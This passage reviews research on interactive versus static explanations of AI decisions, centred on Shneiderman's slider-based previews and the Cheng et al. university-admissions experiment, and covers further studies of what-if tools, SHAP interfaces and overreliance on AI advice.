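Hoque and colleagues propose interactive visualization. One of their examples, TimeFork, lets users explore outcomes in advance by adjusting far more than a few named quantities. The user drags the future path of one stock on a chart, and the model draws how other stocks would probably respond. Thirteen people invested virtual money with it and did better than with fully manual or fully automatic decisions, after less than five minutes of training. Hoque and colleagues concede that the explanation is shallow, because users see how the other stocks respond but not why the model expects it.

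TimeFork works partly because its input and output are both lines on a chart, which investors already know how to read. Visualization can display a quantity well once a designer has found one, but finding one is the hard part for open-ended writing. HaLLMark, another of their examples, is an editor for writing with a large language model. It highlights text from the model in orange and text the model influenced in green, and it keeps a timeline of the writer's requests. Nine of 13 creative writers felt more in control with it than with ChatGPT's standard interface. But the colors and timeline record what has already happened, so HaLLMark is closer to Shneiderman's audit trails than to his previews.

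Shneiderman commented on chatbots in spring 2023, in notes that the conference series HCI International republished as *On the occasion of the 100th Note on "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence"*. He found ChatGPT impressive as a "supertool", his word for software that extends what people can do, but wanted stronger protections against fabrications and abusive language. He supported pausing its spread while development continued. He also believed that better interfaces would help users get what they wanted, but in the notes he did not describe those interfaces or apply his idea of letting users explore outcomes in advance to chatbots.

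In the same notes, he wrote that his approach to explainability had leaned toward step-by-step guidance or "interpretable models". Using interpretable models goes further than the sliders in his talks because it changes the model as well as the interface. It offers little help with today's chatbots, whose models are too large for anyone to follow.

Chatbots already allow some exploration. A user who dislikes a draft letter can ask for a warmer one and compare the two within seconds, before sending either. However, a small change in wording can alter the whole answer, and the same request can produce different answers on different days, so the user learns less from each attempt than from moving a slider. A preview also helps only with qualities that the user can judge by looking. A user can tell whether a letter sounds warm enough, but can't tell just from reading it whether a court case it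 cites is invented.

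## University admissions: an experiment on interactive and static explanations

Shneiderman's argument depends on people learning how a system works by changing its inputs and watching the result. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested whether people learn this way. They asked 199 people to work out how an algorithm chose students for a master's programme. Some could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, while others could only read a static explanation, and everyone then took the same quiz.

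### How the experiment worked

To build the algorithm, the researchers invented 100 applicants whose details followed the published statistics of a public university. Two of the researchers sorted these applicants into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", and the team used the results to train a linear model. Like the invented lender's formula, the model was a weighted sum, in this case of 15 facts about each applicant, including grades and test scores.

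The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 70 percent said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups. A control group saw only a list of the facts the algorithm considers, while the other four saw applicants' profiles with the algorithm's decisions. Two of these four groups had interactive pages, where they could change any fact and see the new decision, and the other two had static pages, where they could only scroll through a fixed set of profiles. One interactive page and one static page also had a bar chart showing how much each fact contributed to the applicant's score and the cutoffs between the four possible decisions. The researchers call the pages with the chart "white-box", because they show the algorithm's inner workings, and the pages without it "black-box".

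One tester of an early version could not tell whether the interactive page had registered a change. To give clearer feedback, as Shneiderman's rules require, the researchers added a loading animation and made the page refresh the decision after every adjustment, even if the decision stayed the same.

The quiz had 12 questions, and participants earned a bonus for correct answers. In five questions, they predicted the algorithm's decision about an applicant or picked the strongest of three applicants. In four, they chose the change that would help an applicant most, such as a higher verbal or quantitative score on the GRE, an American test for graduate school. The other three were about attributes whose names the researchers had hidden. Most people would guess that better grades help without seeing the algorithm, but nobody could guess the effect of raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" from 40 to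 70. Participants also rated how well they understood the algorithm and how much they trusted it.

### What the participants learned

Cheng and colleagues report how far each group differed from the control group. Adding those differences to the control group's averages gives these results:

| Page | Correct answers out of 12 | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Minutes spent | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
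| List of facts only (control) | 4.63 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Static, no chart | 5.18 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Static, with chart | 5.97 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, no chart | 6.94 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, with chart | 7.50 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

Both interactive groups did much better than the control group on the quiz, and only they rated their own understanding significantly higher. The static page with the chart also raised quiz scores. In the researchers' table, the static page without the chart raised scores by about half a question, which could easily be chance, so the table doesn't support their statement that all four pages raised scores.

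They also write that interaction led to about two more correct answers, which is probably a little too high. Their table gives that figure only if they counted the control group together with the people who had the static page without a chart. Compared with people who had the matching static page, those with an interactive page answered 1.76 more questions correctly without the chart and 1.53 more with it. That is still a large gain for a few minutes' work, although even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong.

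People with interactive explanations took a little over four minutes longer than people with the matching static pages. Nobody had a time limit, so people with static pages could have studied them for longer but didn't. Some of the gain may therefore come from people spending more time on a page that gave them something to do.

Trust hardly differed between the groups, although a study of this size could have missed a difference of half a point. The participants' comments suggest why understanding the algorithm better did not increase trust. Some were uneasy about a machine making the final decision, or thought it would overlook exceptional cases. One wanted to make their case to an admissions officer in person. Knowing how the algorithm weighs test scores does not answer any of these objections. The hidden facts also made some people suspicious. Better understanding should increase trust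 only if the algorithm deserves it, and this one had learned from two researchers' opinions of 100 invented students.

### What the experiment can tell us about Shneiderman's argument

The comparison closest to Shneiderman's contrast is between the interactive page without the chart, which offers controls and no explanation, and the static page with the chart, which resembles a feature attribution such as SHAP. The group with the interactive page scored about one question higher, though the researchers did not test that difference separately. The group with both the controls and the chart scored highest, so the results are no reason for a designer to leave the explanation out.

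A linear model is unusually easy to explore because ten more points on a test always add the same amount to the model's score. What a user learns from one applicant therefore holds for all the others. In many machine-learning models, the effect of a test score depends on the rest of the application, so a user would have to try changes on many applicants to learn as much.

The experiment did not test Shneiderman's claim about timing. No participant had applied to the programme or received a decision about themselves, so the results cannot show whether exploring before a decision works better than an explanation afterwards. The researchers also did not measure surprise. People who can predict a decision ought to find it less surprising, and some quiz questions asked for such predictions, but the researchers report only the total score. A direct test would let some applicants use the controls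 before applying, give others the same controls with their decision, and ask both groups how surprised they were.

### Making post-hoc explanations interactive

Shneiderman contrasts post-hoc explanations with interactive interfaces, but a designer can combine them. Chromik did so in *Making SHAP Rap* with SHAPRap, an interface for exploring SHAP explanations of loan decisions. Users play private lenders on a crowd-lending website and see an AI prediction of whether each borrower will default. SHAPRap colors a fact about the borrower green if it lowered the predicted risk and red if it raised the risk. Users can sort the borrowers, check how the same fact affected other predictions, and point at parts of the screen to get an explanation in plain English. They cannot change a borrower's details and rerun the model, as sliders would let them do, so they are exploring the explanations rather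 than the model itself.

Sixteen people used SHAPRap for 10 to 15 minutes and then tried to predict the AI's output for six borrowers. Six participants did worse than random guessing. Another six rated their understanding at the middle of the scale or higher and had low prediction errors. One participant understood the charts but found it hard to apply them to the borrowers. This was a formative study, which designers run to improve a prototype. It had no control group, so it cannot show whether the interactive features helped.

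Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues (2025) make users do more of the thinking in *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations*. Users look at a SHAP chart and type what they believe it shows. A language model turns this into a precise claim, and the software highlights the relevant part of the chart or draws a new one to check the claim. In a preliminary study of 25 people, participants who had misread the first chart without noticing spotted their mistake 56 percent of the time after seeing the improved version. The study had no control group, so we cannot tell how many would have spotted it by looking again.

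Researchers use "interactive" for very different kinds of controls, and a result for one kind may not hold for another. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), an exploratory study of image recognition with 24 participants, some sliders only show or hide parts of an explanation based on their importance. Another control lets users edit the image and see whether the prediction changes, which is much closer to Shneiderman's idea.

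### Professionals who use a model's advice

Being able to predict what an algorithm will decide directly helps a university applicant, who wants to know the decision and how to change it. An admissions officer or judge who receives a model's advice needs to know when that advice is wrong. They could predict the model perfectly and still follow its wrong advice.

What-if tools seem most useful to people who can recognize a model's mistakes. In 2024, Das Antar, Molaei and colleagues built one such tool, *VIME*, for engineers who check models that make a series of predictions over time. Fourteen machine-learning experts compared it with an adapted version of Google's What-If Tool, using one model that detects aggressive driving and another that forecasts the behaviour of people with multiple sclerosis. In one VIME scenario, the driving model predicts that a car can slow from over 50 miles per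 hour to a full stop within a short intersection, which any driver would know is impossible. The experts found it easier to identify and explain wrong decisions with VIME, and 12 of the 14 chose it when they could explore a model freely. Both tools were interactive, so the study didn't test whether either is better than a static explanation.

The defendant panel with sliders for age and prior crimes comes from *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, a much larger study that did make this comparison. Researchers recruited 1,296 people for each of three tasks. In two of them, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, and in the third they guessed people's professions from short biographies. Some participants saw static highlights of the most important facts or words, while others could also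 change the input and see how the prediction changed.

The what-if controls did not make people's judgments more accurate or make people less likely to agree with wrong predictions. Participants who had them during training or the main task took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the rest. Even so, people in both defendant tasks were more likely to find the assistance useful when they had the controls. In one of these tasks, they were also more likely to name race and sex among the facts that had most influenced their decisions. Race did help predict the outcome in that dataset, but the researchers worry that interactive explanations reinforce people's biases.

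These findings are compatible with the admissions experiment because participants there had to predict the algorithm's decisions, while participants here had to predict what a defendant would do. On defendants like those in its training data, the AI was right only about two-thirds of the time, and people can know how such a model works without knowing which of its predictions are wrong.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) found in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* that a set of interactive explanations can make people rely too much on an AI's advice. Their 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. One group received only the advice, while another also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, a counterfactual explanation and a what-if tool.

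When a participant's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, people with only the advice kept their correct answer 57 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people with the dashboard. When the AI was right and the participant had been wrong, the dashboard group switched to the correct answer 50 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the advice-only group, but this difference was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was 65 percent with the dashboard and 62 percent without it, which was also not a significant difference, and the dashboard group took 34 minutes instead of 22. A third group could ask a large language model chatbot about the explanations. They kept their correct answers only 11 percent of the time when the AI's advice was wrong.

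He and his colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding, which led them to overestimate the AI. This is a serious warning for banks that want to give such dashboards to staff. But the experiment cannot show that interactivity caused the harm, because it had no group with static explanations and the dashboard combined the what-if tool with four other methods. The participants were also online workers rather than loan officers, and most had no background in machine learning.

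Static explanations can increase reliance too. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), counterfactual explanations made people rely more on the AI and reduced their mental effort, particularly when the AI was right, but people found these explanations harder to understand. Feature-based explanations did not improve accuracy.

More information can also take more effort to use than it is worth. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compares ways of supporting decisions about managing diabetes. Written explanations significantly improved accuracy, while charts of past performance brought only a borderline improvement. The researchers attribute this to the extra effort of reading the charts. They did not test what-if tools, but sliders require similar effort from a busy doctor.

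### People subject to the decision

Most of this worry about overreliance does not apply to people seeking a loan or a university place, because they have to deal with the model's decision, right or wrong, rather than choose whether to follow its advice. They risk spending months on a change that does not help. The results for dashboards are therefore weak evidence against giving sliders to applicants, and the admissions experiment is weak evidence for giving sliders to admissions officers.

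*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) summarizes research on people in the applicant's position. These people generally find counterfactual explanations easier to act on than lists of important features, especially after a bad outcome. However, a counterfactual that does not fit their needs may be worse than a list. They also prefer tailored plans and are more satisfied if they can state their preferences, but plans that follow those preferences do not consistently satisfy them more. Their satisfaction may come partly from being asked, as with the recommender controls that had random effects.

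Designers are still improving sliders for this group. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) proposes coloring each slider to show the score the model would give at every point along it. Users can see which changes would help before they move anything, and the colors update after each move. This should reduce the searching that makes ordinary sliders slow, but users still change only one input at a time and could miss a good combination.

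Few studies directly compare interactive and static explanations. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 articles containing 121 user studies. Of the 85 articles that described their designs in detail, 44 used interactive explanations, 42 used static ones, and only one used both. The true number must be higher, since the admissions experiment and the defendant study each used both. Of the 121 studies, 81 were small, with fewer than 100 participants.

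*Explanation User Interfaces*, the other large review from 2025, covers 146 papers and counts 95 interactive interfaces and 47 static ones. It lists 53 controlled experiments, but these do not necessarily compare interactive explanations with static ones, since an experiment can also compare two interactive designs or test an explanation against none. Researchers measured trust in 33 papers and task performance in 14, though trust was the only measure that did not change in the admissions experiment.
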